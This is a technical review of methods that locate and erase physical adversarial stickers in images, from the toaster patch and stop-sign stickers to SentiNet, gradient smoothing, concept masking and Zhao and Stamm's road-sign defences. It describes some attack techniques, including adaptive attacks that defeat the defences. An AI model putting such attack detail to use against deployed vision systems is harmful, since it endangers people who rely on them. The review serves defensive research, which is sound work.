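# Locating physical adversarial stickers in an image when no ground-truth mask is available

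## The sticker, the mask and the two-step defence

A physical adversarial sticker is a printed pattern that someone fixes to an object so that a computer vision model misreads it. The model is usually an image classifier or an object detector. A classifier gives a whole picture one label, such as "stop sign", with a confidence between 0 and 100%. A detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels each box. Both are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled photographs, and both can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make them fail.

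Most early adversarial examples were digital, made by changing every pixel of an image file by an amount too small for a person to notice. This works poorly on a street, where the attacker controls neither the image file nor the background, and where a camera may not register such faint changes. A sticker changes only a small region, but the change can be as strong and visible as the attacker likes. Such a change is called a patch, whether it is a printed pattern that a camera photographs or a pattern that an experimenter pastes into an image file.

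The harmful pixels are grouped in one or a few places, so a natural defence is to find them and then remove them. But the defender does not know where they are.

### Two early attacks

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 output "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was universal, meaning that one print could work across many scenes, positions and sizes. The researchers also pasted a picture of a real toaster into test images as a control. It was much less effective than the patch, so resemblance to a toaster cannot be the main explanation for the sticker's effect.

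Brown and colleagues believed, but did not test directly, that the sticker works because the network finds it more salient than any real object. A classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so they reasoned that it learns to pick out the most salient one. They also reported that, against a third-party phone app, the sticker had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. They expected an object detector to label the patch "toaster" and treat the rest of the image normally. Later attacks on detectors went further. In a hiding attack, which *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes as one of the two main types, the patch makes the detector miss the object that carries it, often a person.

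The other founding attack used road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and a classifier for common US road signs labelled every photograph "Speed Limit 45". They also drove towards the sign with a phone camera on the car and took every tenth frame of the video. The classifier made the same error in 84.8% of those frames, but labelled a clean stop sign correctly in every frame of the comparison videos. The stickers resembled graffiti, which gives a passer-by little reason for suspicion.

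Eykholt and colleagues attacked only classifiers, and they cropped the sign out of each photograph by hand. When they later used a looser, partly random crop, the classifier output the attacker's chosen label about 70% of the time on average.

The two attacks seem to act on the model in different ways. In the still photographs of the stop sign, the classifier's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79%, and "stop" was its second choice in 13 of the 15 positions, so the sign itself was still contributing to the output. With the toaster sticker, the classifier had hardly any confidence left in "banana". Zhao and Stamm (2021) write in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* that the toaster patch captures the classifier's attention, while the road-sign stickers work together with the content of the scene. A defence that searches for the most conspicuous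 region may therefore suit one attack better than the other. Both attacks influenced later work, and the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) credits the toaster patch in particular with inspiring later patch attacks.

### The attacked image as an equation

Zhao and Stamm describe an attacked scene with a short formula, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

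I = (1 − M) · S + M · P

The formula applies to each pixel separately. I is the image the model receives, S is the scene as the camera would have recorded it without the sticker, and P is the sticker's colour at that pixel. M is the mask, which is 1 where the sticker is and 0 everywhere else, so I equals P inside the sticker and S outside it. For the toaster patch, M marks a single region and P can be any colour. For the stop sign, M marks several separate regions and P is black or white.

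Most of the literature uses some version of this equation. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a function that scales and rotates the patch before it goes into the image. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues) reverses the mask convention, using 0 inside the patch and 1 outside, so M and 1 − M swap places in its formula.

The equation sets no limit on how far P may differ from S, so defences against faint digital changes tend to help little here. It also multiplies the scene under the sticker by zero, so those pixels are absent from the attacked image and a defence can at best guess what they were. The equation is exact for a pasted patch but approximate for a printed one, because lighting, the curve of the surface and blur all alter the colours that reach the camera.

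### Finding the patch, then removing it

The two-step defence follows from the equation. In the first step, the defender computes an estimated mask, R, from the image alone. In the second, the defender replaces every pixel that R marks. If I is the incoming image and F is the replacement content, the cleaned image is:

D = (1 − R) · I + R · F

The model then processes D as it would any other picture. Because the defence leaves the model unchanged, it can protect many different classifiers or detectors.

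The simplest choice for F is a single colour. Jing and colleagues fill the region with black, reasoning that once the location is accurate enough, removal only has to cancel the patch's effect. The alternative is inpainting, which fills the region with content inferred from its surroundings. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, trained one network to locate the patch and another to inpaint the region, and reported an average recovery success rate of 57%. Wang and colleagues use an inpainting network that others had trained. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, for both steps.

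If R equals M exactly, substituting the first equation into the second gives D = (1 − M) · S + M · F. The sticker's colours, P, drop out, so it no longer matters what the attacker printed. If R is 0 where M is 1, the defence has missed part of the sticker, which stays in the image and may still work. The defence can also erase ordinary scene, at pixels where R is 1 and M is 0, which researchers call false positive pixels.

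An oracle mask is the true mask, or something very close to it, that the experimenter gives to the defender. It separates errors in finding the sticker from errors in removing it. If the model still gives wrong answers with an oracle mask, locating the sticker is not the cause. Either the replacement content is poor or the sticker covered something the model needed. If the model gives wrong answers only with an estimated mask, the cause is the locating step. Zhao and Stamm ran this comparison on photographs of road signs, with known, estimated and random masks.

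A deployed system has no oracle mask because it receives only the finished image. An experimenter who pastes a patch into a file knows M because they chose it, and one who photographs a sticker can mark its outline afterwards. In deployment, the attacker decides where the sticker goes, and its outline in the image changes with distance and angle. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the defender does not know the number, shape, size or position of the patches in advance. Other work assumes that the defender knows a little more. *CertMask* (2025), for example, assumes that the defender knows the patch's size but not its position.

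Detecting an attack in an image, locating the patch and recovering the correct output are separate tasks. DetectorGuard, a defence for object detectors, does only the first. It raises an alert but does not remove the patch, and Jing and colleagues object that this leaves the detector useless for as long as the attack lasts. A driverless car that gets only an alert still cannot read the sign. Locating the patch helps recover the correct output but does not guarantee it, since the patch may cover the part of the object needed to identify it.

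The "right answer" can mean two things. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) aims to restore whatever the model would have output on the clean image. That output can be wrong. The road-sign classifier of Eykholt and colleagues, for example, mislabelled about 9% of its ordinary test images. Zhao and Stamm use a stricter standard and count a success only when the defended image receives its true label. In their oracle test, they told the defender which images were under attack and where the sticker was, so the test measured only how well the removal worked.

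### Measuring a mask

Three measures describe how well an estimated mask fits the true patch. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both the mask and the patch, divided by the number in either. Coverage is the share of the patch that the mask covers. Mask precision is the share of the mask that lies on the patch.

They can disagree. For example, an image of 416 by 416 pixels, the size Zheng and colleagues use in their benchmark, has 173,056 pixels, and a square patch of 60 by 60 covers 3,600 of them, about 2%. Suppose one defence marks exactly half of the patch and nothing else, while another marks a 120 by 120 square that contains the whole patch.

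| | Half mask | Wide mask |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels marked | 1,800 | 14,400 |
| Patch pixels marked | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Patch pixels missed | 1,800 | 0 |
| False positive pixels | 0 | 10,800 |
| IoU | 1,800 / 3,600 = 0.5 | 3,600 / 14,400 = 0.25 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mask precision | 1 | 0.25 |

The half mask scores higher on IoU and precision, and the wide mask scores higher on coverage. Which one does less damage depends on things these metrics don't measure. The half mask leaves 1,800 pixels of adversarial pattern in the image, which may or may not be enough to mislead the model. The wide mask removes the whole pattern but also erases 10,800 ordinary pixels, about 6% of the image. If the patch is on a blank wall, that loss probably does no harm. If it is in the middle of a stop sign 120 pixels across, the defence erases the sign, and even a perfect inpainting method would have only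 the surrounding street to work from.

Coverage and precision are each easy to satisfy alone. A mask over the entire image has a coverage of 1, and a mask of a single pixel inside the patch has a precision of 1. Jing and colleagues acknowledge the problem with coverage and note that removing large areas of ordinary image will lower the detector's accuracy. However, Wang and colleagues deliberately enlarge their masks slightly before inpainting, because they found that the repaired region then blends better with its surroundings, so the mask with the highest IoU may not give the best final image.

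Names also vary. Some papers call coverage "intersection over area" (IoA), but the area is not always that of the true patch. Jing and colleagues divide by the area of a candidate region when they decide whether to include it in the mask, and by the area of the true patch when they evaluate the result. They report a "patch localization recall", the share of patches that a defence finds, and so do Wang and colleagues. Jing and colleagues count a patch as found when coverage is at least 0.5, while Wang and colleagues require an IoU above 0.5. In the example above, both masks meet the first threshold and neither meets the second, so the two groups' recall figures are not comparable.

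Two further measures concern the model's output. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the model is still fooled. Success can mean that the model outputs the attacker's chosen label or any wrong label, and the two rates can differ widely. When Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a coffee mug, a classifier output the intended "cash machine" in 71.4% of the photographs but some wrong label in all of them. Average precision (AP), the standard accuracy score for object detectors, is the area under a curve that plots the share of predicted boxes that are correct against the share of real objects found. mAP is the mean of AP over all object classes. The IoU that often appears beside AP, as in "AP@0.5", compares a predicted box with the true box around an object and does not measure how well the patch was located. More accurate masks do not guarantee better scores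 on these output measures. In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, the defence with the most accurate masks did not leave the lowest attack success rate.

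## 2018 to 2020: searching where the model looks and where texture is sharp

The first defences to estimate a mask from the image alone appeared in 2018 and relied on two assumptions. The attention assumption is that a patch dominates the model's output, so the pixels that most influence it should lie inside the patch. The texture assumption is that neighbouring pixels differ more sharply inside a patch than in natural content.

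Both kinds of defence compute a "gradient" for each pixel, but the word means something different in each, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. In an attention method, the gradient is how much the model's output changes when the pixel changes slightly, so the defender needs access to the model. In a texture method, it is the difference between a pixel and its neighbours, which the defender can compute from the image alone.

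Most of the early tests used patches that researchers had pasted into image files. Some used the toaster patch, and others used LaVAN (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), an attack that places a square of visible noise beside the main object and can cover as little as 2% of the image. Because the noise doesn't overlap the object, a defence that correctly locates and erases it removes little that the classifier needs.

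### Digital watermarking

Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treated a patch as something the defender has to find and remove, like a watermark on a photograph. He observed that the most influential pixels in a patched image form a dense cluster at the patch, while those in a natural image are more scattered.

His defence first runs the classifier and takes its top label. It then builds a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to that label's score. To do this it uses guided backpropagation, which works backwards through the network and discards negative signals on the way. The defence marks the pixels above a threshold, fills small holes in the marked regions and drops any region below a minimum area. Finally, it sets the remaining marked pixels to zero.

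Hayes also tested a version with an oracle mask. It inpaints the masked region from the boundary inwards, using nearby known pixels. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each version reversed on VGG-19, a classifier similar to VGG16. The images came from a random sample of 400 in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The attacker optimised each patch until the classifier was 90% confident in the target label.

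| Share of image covered | LaVAN, oracle mask | LaVAN, estimated mask | Toaster patch, oracle mask | Toaster patch, estimated mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 67.2% | 88.7% | 53.8% |
| 25% | 68.5% | 15.3% | 66.2% | 9.0% |

Results with the estimated mask are about one percentage point worse for the smallest patches and more than 50 points worse for the largest. Some of that gap may come from the removal step, since one version inpaints the masked area and the other only blanks it.

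The defence did worse against a weaker attack. When Hayes stopped optimising the LaVAN noise as soon as the classifier gave any wrong label, the defence reversed 63% of attacks at 2% coverage, while the oracle version reversed 99%. He attributes this to the defence's reliance on strong gradient signals, which a patch that only just succeeds in changing the label does not produce.

It also failed when he spread the adversarial pixels over the whole image. With 2% of pixels altered this way, the success rate fell from 98.0% to 4.6%. This attack is better suited to someone who can edit the image file than to someone using a physical sticker.

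A more basic problem is that every image has some most influential pixels, even if it contains no patch. On clean images, the defence lowered VGG-19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) repeated the test with Inception v3 on 50,000 ImageNet images and found a larger loss, from 75.6% to 52.8%. Accuracy was higher, at 67.7%, when a patch covered 2% of each image. In a clean image the most influential pixels belong to the object, so the defence erases the object, whereas a patch draws the mask away from it.

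### SentiNet

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) added a second test to tell a patch from an ordinary object. A universal patch should fool the classifier in almost any picture, but a piece cut from an ordinary object should not.

SentiNet finds the suspicious region with Grad-CAM, a method for drawing a heatmap of the areas that support a given label. In simplified notation, the heatmap is:

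H = max(0, Σ αₖ · Aₖ)

Each Aₖ is a coarse grid that records where in the image the network responds to a particular feature. The weight αₖ is the average effect of that grid's values on the label's score. SentiNet keeps every location where the heat exceeds 15% of its maximum.

The resulting region may include ordinary objects as well as the patch. SentiNet therefore divides the image into segments, classifies each one, and takes the two most confident labels other than the label of the whole image. It draws a heatmap for each of these labels and removes from the original region any areas the heatmaps share with it, producing several candidate masks.

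SentiNet then pastes each candidate region onto a set of clean images, 100 in the tests, and counts how many get the same label as the suspect image. A large region could change many labels just by covering up objects, so SentiNet also fills the same shape with an inert pattern, usually random noise, pastes that onto the images and records the classifier's average confidence. An adversarial patch should fool the classifier on many images, while its inert copy should leave the confidence high. SentiNet learns the normal range of the two measurements from clean images and raises an alert when an image falls outside it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

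Chou and colleagues put the toaster patch at random positions on 400 ImageNet images, covering about 25% of each. The patch fooled VGG16 on 338 of them. SentiNet detected 333 of those attacks (98.5%) and raised a false alarm on 4.8% of clean images.

In an early test of a locator on a real sticker, Chou and colleagues also filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The patch fooled the undefended classifier in all 541 frames where it appeared. SentiNet detected it in 93.7% of those frames and raised a false alarm in 9.8% of the 610 clean frames. The test involved one object and one well-known patch, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on other scenes. SentiNet also took about 2.5 seconds per image, which the researchers considered potentially impractical for autonomous driving.

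These figures measure detection. Chou and colleagues suggest that the mask could also be used to remove the patch, but they do not report how often this would restore the correct label.

SentiNet's developers expected it to struggle with very large patches, attacks made of separate pieces, and patches that work only on particular images. It found both patches in 97.4% of images with two toaster patches, but a single toaster patch is usually enough to fool the classifier. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues are harder, because they are separate pieces designed to turn one particular sign into another. If SentiNet pasted them onto a photograph of a dog, the classifier would probably not output "Speed Limit 45", and SentiNet would then treat the stickers as harmless.

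### How much attention a patch attracts

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, measured how well the attention assumption holds. They put a patch in the top-left corner of 50,000 ImageNet images, covering 8.2% of the area, and calculated how much of the Grad-CAM heat fell inside it. Evenly spread heat would give 8.2%, but the average was 76% for patches designed to produce a chosen label and 51% for patches designed to produce any wrong label. The assumption therefore holds well on average for ordinary patches, though about half of the heat fell outside the second kind.

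An attacker can also design a patch that produces less heat in the heatmap. Subramanya and colleagues reduced the patch's share of the total heat from 76% to 7%, and their patches still produced the chosen label on 78% of images.

Chou and colleagues had tried a similar attack on SentiNet. Only about 10% of their attempts both fooled the classifier and stayed hidden, and they concluded that a patch has to be salient to work. The two results may differ because Chou and colleagues required each patch to work on many images, while Subramanya and colleagues optimised theirs for each image in this experiment. If so, the attention assumption is more reliable for universal patches than for patches made for one scene.

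### Local Gradients Smoothing

Naseer and colleagues looked for sharp texture instead. Their method, Local Gradients Smoothing, has four steps.

1. Measure the gradient at each pixel. If ∂x/∂a and ∂x/∂b are the changes in brightness in the horizontal and vertical directions, the gradient is √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²).
2. Rescale the gradients so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Call the result g.
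3. Divide the map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. Keep the values of g in blocks where their average exceeds 0.1, and set g to 0 in all other blocks.
4. Darken each pixel in proportion to what remains: T(x) = x · (1 − λg). The constant λ controls the strength, and the method limits λg to the range from 0 to 1.

In the notation of the two-step defence, R equals λg and the replacement content F is black. R can therefore fall between 0 and 1, so the method dims some pixels without erasing them. The third step protects ordinary objects. When Naseer and colleagues applied the smoothing to the whole image, it damaged the structure of these objects and lowered accuracy on clean images.

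A small example shows which stickers this test can find. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and we assume that the gradients in each image already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling changes nothing. One sticker is a noisy patch whose pixels alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 in a chessboard pattern. The other is a flat black rectangle of brightness 0.05 on a surface of brightness 0.65. The table covers three blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, with λ set to 2.3.

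| | Inside the noisy patch | Across one edge of the rectangle | Inside the rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal change | 0.6 | 0.6 at 15 pixels, 0 at the other 210 | 0 |
| Vertical change | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.85 at every pixel | 0.6 at 15 pixels, 0 at the other 210 | 0 |
| Block average | 0.85 | 15 × 0.6 / 225 = 0.04 | 0 |
| Above 0.1? | Yes | No | No |
| Result | λg reaches its limit of 1, so the block turns black | No change | No change |

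The method erases the noisy patch but not the rectangle. The rectangle responds only at its edges, where the average is too low to pass the threshold. In an image with softer edges overall, rescaling would raise the values and the edge block might pass. The defence would then darken a thin line around a rectangle that is already black. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because the white letters on a stop sign also have sharp edges.

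Naseer and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 ImageNet images with digital LaVAN noise near the border, where it was least likely to cover the object. Noise over about 2% of the image reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 from 75.6% to 11.0%, and smoothing with λ = 2.3 restored it to 70.9%. At about 4% coverage, accuracy was 0.8% without smoothing and 69.4% with it. Smoothing lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.6 percentage points, much less than digital watermarking did. A weaker setting, λ = 1.5, reduced that loss to 2.9 points, but accuracy at 4% coverage fell to 55.7%. They also tested 1,000 images with a toaster patch, again digital, over 10% of the area, and the classifier labelled 90.5% of them correctly after smoothing.

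Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023) developed the texture idea further in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*. They divide the image into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and compute each block's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. They treat a block as suspicious if its total variation exceeds Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles of total variation across the image's blocks, so the threshold adapts to how busy the scene is. They then remove suspicious blocks completely and inpaint them.

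They compared it with Local Gradients Smoothing on 100 images and six classifiers. With one patch per image, the classifiers labelled an average of 62 images correctly with the new method and 58 with Local Gradients Smoothing. With four patches, the averages were 23 and 14. In a small test with a real joystick and sandal, the correct label was among the classifier's top three in 9 of 10 patched scenes, up from 2 without the defence. Some clean blocks also crossed the threshold, especially when the blocks were small. A block inside the flat black rectangle has a total variation of 0, so this method would miss it too.

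### Attackers who know the defence

Chiang and colleagues tested digital watermarking and Local Gradients Smoothing against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They used square patches in the corners of ImageNet images. They first repeated the ordinary attacks and got results broadly similar to the published ones, then made the optimisation take the defence into account.

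| Defence | Patch size in pixels | Accuracy, ordinary attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% |

Naseer and colleagues had also run an adaptive test, in which the attack succeeded on only 18% of images. Their attack ignored the smoothing step when calculating how to improve the patch, while Chiang and colleagues included it. Chiang and colleagues also counted any wrong label as a success, which is easier to achieve than a chosen label. Even so, an accuracy of 3% contradicts most of the original claim, and the high scores from 2018 apply only to attackers who do not know about the defence.

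### Concept-Based Masking

Later methods elaborate on the attention idea. *Concept-Based Masking* (October 2025) looks for influential "concepts" instead of influential pixels. A concept here is a pattern of activity inside the network that tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as a texture or part of an object.

The defence takes its concepts from an existing method called CRAFT. For each class, it collects images that the classifier assigns to that class and records the activity of an intermediate layer as a matrix A. CRAFT then approximates this matrix as a product of two smaller ones:

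A ≈ U · W

Each row of W is a concept, and U records how strongly each concept is present in each piece of an image. Neither matrix has negative entries, so concepts cannot cancel each other out. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that CRAFT repeats this factorisation to find concepts at a suitable level of detail. CRAFT then ranks the concepts by their Sobol index, which measures how much of the variation in the classifier's output comes from varying a given concept.

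For a new image, the defence takes the predicted class and that class's two highest-ranked concepts. It maps where each concept is active and blurs the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map. If a patch has caused a wrong prediction, the blur should fall on whatever most resembles the wrong class. The defence does this to every image without checking whether an attack is present.

The tests used ResNet-50, another standard classifier, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The researchers counted only images on which the attack had succeeded, so the undefended accuracy was 0%. With the defence, the classifier recovered its original label on 94.4% of images with patches covering 1% of the image, 96.0% at 2% and 95.9% at 3%. On clean images, it kept its label 97.9% of the time. PatchCleanser, a certified defence that needs to know the patch size, scored between 90.3% and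 92.2% on the patched images.

Blurring 2% of pixels per map instead of 5% reduced recovery from 3% patches to 52.1%, so the good results depend on a mask much larger than the patch. Two maps at 5% each cover between 5% and 10% of the image, so for a 1% patch the mask precision cannot exceed 0.2. The extra blur does little harm on Imagenette, where the classifier only has to separate ten quite different classes, but it might do more on road signs, where a single digit can decide the label.

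The paper mentions printed stickers as a motivation but reports no test with them, no adaptive attack, and no measure of how well the blurred pixels match the patch. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the concepts and that the method may blur pixels next to the patch instead of the patch itself.

### When the attention assumption should hold

The assumption should hold for a compact patch that produces the attacker's label by itself, with high confidence and in many scenes. The toaster patch is one example, as are many of the patches in the tests above.

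Searching where the model looks should fail when the wrong label depends on the sticker and the object together. Zhao and Stamm found that, on stickered road signs, the highlighted region of the heat map could move off the sign or cover nearly all of it. They add that black and white stickers have too little texture for gradient methods to find, so neither the heat map nor a search for sharp texture reliably locates them.

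Digital watermarking, SentiNet and Concept-Based Masking all start from the label that the model outputs and look for its cause. A hiding attack can make an object detector miss a person completely, leaving no box or label for that person to start from. A defender would need to trace something else, such as the scores of candidate boxes that the detector discarded.

Even when a patch attracts the model's attention, other parts of the image may attract it too. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) applies the idea to models that control robots from camera images. It compares the camera image with position readings from the robot's own sensors and looks for the pixels that contribute most to any mismatch. Both the patch and the robot's body score highly. The defence can exclude the body because the sensors indicate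 where it should appear in the image, but a road sign classifier has no comparable information about which pixels belong to the sign and which to the sticker.

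## 2021: road-sign stickers defended with known, estimated and random masks

Both kinds of search can miss the black and white stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on road signs, and Zhao and Stamm built a defence for this case. Erasing the hottest region would miss the stickers on one of their example signs, where the heat moved off the sign, and would remove the other sign along with its stickers, because the heat covered nearly all of it.

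Two heatmaps are weak evidence on their own. A later attack, *IAP* (2025), used a different kind of patch, designed to have low visibility. For about 70% of those patches, the region of highest attention did not overlap the patch.

Searching for sharp texture may miss plain stickers. In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) compared the frequency spectrum of a stop sign, which separates fine detail from broad shapes, with and without stickers. They saw no significant difference, but the output of the network's first layer had spikes where the stickers were. A plain sticker may therefore leave a clearer trace inside the network than in the image, although Raju and Lipasti used this finding to suppress the spikes and did not draw a mask from them.

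Zhao and Stamm also ran the older defences on their own photographs of stickered signs. Local Gradients Smoothing corrected none of them, as expected from the example of the flat black rectangle. Digital watermarking corrected 22%.

### Six signs and 90 photographs

The researchers bought six US road signs: pedestrian crossing, stop, yield, signal ahead, speed limit 25 and speed limit 45. They attacked LISA-CNN, a small classifier trained by Eykholt and colleagues and named after its dataset of US sign images. It has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They write that it has 17 classes but list only 16. Sixteen fits the rest of the study, because each of the six signs then has 15 possible wrong labels, which makes 90 pairs.

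They first photographed each clean sign from 11 angles and used these 66 pictures to compute the attacks. For each pair, they projected the finished digital design onto the real sign and placed black and white stickers where the design showed them. They then took one photograph from the front and cropped it to about 340 by 340 pixels.

The classifier labelled all the clean signs correctly. It mislabelled all 90 stickered signs, an untargeted success rate of 100%, and gave the attacker's chosen label to 86 of them (95.56%).

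Zhao and Stamm used real stickers because they had found that defences behave very differently on photographs and on digital simulations.

### Three levels of knowledge

In the "non-blind" case, the defender knows that the sign carries stickers and has an oracle mask. The mask comes from the attack's digital design, so it matches the real sticker positions closely but not exactly.

The "semi-blind" defender knows how the attack works but does not know whether a given image contains one. This defender can estimate the mask by repeating the attack:

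1. Run the classifier and assume that its top label, t, is the one the attacker wanted.
2. For each other label j, compute an attack that would turn a sign of class j into t, and keep the mask R(j, t) that results.
3. Use some or all of these masks to repair the image.

If the classifier outputs "speed limit 45", for example, one mask marks where stickers would make a stop sign look like that class, and another does the same for a yield sign. The defender can compute all the masks in advance.

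Zhao and Stamm rank the candidates to avoid using every mask. They reason that small stickers push an image only just across the boundary between two classes, so the true label should still have one of the next highest scores. Eykholt and colleagues' photographs support this, since "stop" usually had the second-highest score. The ranked version uses the masks for the k labels that score highest after t.

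The semi-blind defence also runs on clean images. It treats a clean stop sign as another sign disguised as a stop sign and repaints the places where the stickers would have been.

The "blind" defender knows nothing about the attack and chooses square windows at random. Zhao and Stamm tried windows that could overlap and non-overlapping windows from a fixed grid. The grid worked better, and the best setting marked 62.5% of the grid's 8×8-pixel blocks. LISA-CNN takes 32×32-pixel images, which contain 16 such blocks, so each random mask marks ten.

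These random masks are therefore generated without estimating where the stickers are. If the stickers touch four blocks, the chance that one mask covers all four is (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (16 × 15 × 14 × 13), or about 12%, so most masks would leave part of the pattern in place. The defence assumes that an adversarial pattern is more fragile than the sign beneath it, so disturbing part of the pattern may be enough.

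### Repairing the image

The study compares two ways of changing the marked pixels. Remapping recolours them by a fixed rule, which can turn them all white, turn them all black, or turn those above a brightness threshold black and those below it white. The threshold rule in effect swaps the colours of the stickers. The other method, reconstruction, inpaints the marked area.

A defender with several masks can apply them in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, each repair starts from the result of the previous one, and the classifier sees only the final image. In parallel, each mask produces its own repaired copy of the original, and the classifier processes all the copies.

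The parallel version needs a rule for combining the results. Majority voting takes the label that the most copies receive. Softmax fusion adds up the classifier's scores:

v = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ

Each vᵢ lists one repaired copy's scores for all the classes, and the final label is the class with the largest total in v. A copy with a confident label therefore counts for more than one with an uncertain label.

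### Three scores

The defence rate (DR) is the share of successfully attacked images that receive their true label after the defence. The classification drop (CD) is the accuracy that the defence loses on clean images. Post-defence accuracy (PDA) combines the two. If p is the share of images that carry an attack and CA is the classifier's accuracy on clean images, then:

PDA = (1 − p) · (CA − CD) + p · DR

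This form holds when the attack always causes an error, as it did here. Zhao and Stamm set p to 0.5, so the undefended classifier, which labels every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, scores 0.5.

The best PDA at each level of knowledge was:

| Mask | Repair | Defence rate | Classification drop | PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Oracle | Threshold remapping | 0.9222 | 0 | 0.9611 |
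| Estimated | Reconstruction, three ranked masks in sequence | 0.7001 | 0 | 0.8501 |
| Random | Reconstruction, 100 masks in parallel with softmax fusion | 0.4102 | 0.0017 | 0.7043 |

Accuracy falls with less information about the stickers. PDA understates the drop because half of the score comes from clean images that the classifier already labelled correctly. The defence rate falls by 22 percentage points from the oracle mask to the estimated masks, and by another 29 points from the estimated masks to the random masks.

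### Comparing like with like

The table changes the repair method along with the mask, so its gaps are not the effect of the mask alone. Following each repair method separately gives a different picture of the defence rate:

| Repair | Oracle mask | Estimated masks | Random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.6778 | 0.7001 | 0.4102 |
| Threshold remapping | 0.9222 | 0.6453 | 0.1271 at most |

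Reconstruction does no better with the oracle mask than with the estimated ones, while threshold remapping gets steadily worse as the mask does.

Even these rows mix sequential and parallel repairs. A stricter comparison uses six masks in parallel with softmax fusion throughout. Reconstruction's defence rate is then almost the same with estimated masks (0.3514) as with random blocks (0.3501). Threshold remapping does better than reconstruction with estimated masks, at 0.6453, but much worse with random blocks, at 0.1255.

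An example suggests why. Suppose the plain part of a sign has a brightness of 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the threshold is 0.5.

| Marked pixel | Before | After threshold remapping | After ideal reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White sticker | 0.95 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Black sticker | 0.05 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Plain sign, marked by mistake | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Threshold remapping reverses the attacker's pattern on the stickers, but on the plain sign it adds a bright white block, much like another sticker. Reconstruction leaves the plain sign nearly unchanged, so a misplaced mask does less harm, although it can still damage letters and symbols.

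Remapping everything to white or to black gave defence rates of only 0.4339 and 0.4556 with the oracle mask. Zhao and Stamm point out that each remapping affects only about half the stickers, since turning a white sticker white changes nothing.

The paper attributes reconstruction's modest result with the oracle mask to misalignment between the digital mask and the real stickers. If the mask misses a thin strip along a sticker's edge, the inpainting algorithm probably treats the strip as part of the surroundings and spreads its colour into the repaired area. The strip should matter less for threshold remapping, which still reverses most of the sticker.

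The difference between 0.6778 and 0.7001 is only about two photographs out of 90, so it is safer to treat the two results as equal. If reconstruction does work better with estimated masks than with the oracle mask, the reason may be that three estimated masks together mark a larger area than one digital mask and may cover edges that it misses.

### What ranking the masks achieved

The number of masks and how they were chosen also mattered. The table below gives results for reconstruction in sequence, with the defence rate before the slash and the classification drop after it. In the last column, the researchers always included the mask for the correct pair of signs and chose any others at random.

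| Masks used | Chosen at random | Ranked by score | Correct mask included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2815 / 0.0556 | 0.3780 / 0 | 0.6778 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.4237 / 0.0556 | 0.6336 / 0 | 0.6623 / 0.0333 |
| 3 | 0.5350 / 0.0834 | 0.7001 / 0 | 0.6855 / 0.0667 |
| 5 | 0.6648 / 0.1389 | 0.7000 / 0 | 0.7044 / 0.1333 |

The correct mask accounts for most of the defence rate, since adding four more masks raises it by less than three points. A single mask chosen at random is the correct one about a sixth of the time, so the wrong masks must correct about 20% of the images for the average defence rate to reach 0.2815. Masks for different signs with the same target label probably overlap.

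Ranking produces a useful set with two or three masks and avoids the damage that random choices do to clean images. However, the candidates came only from the six signs the researchers owned. Ranking all 15 alternatives would have created more chances for wrong choices.

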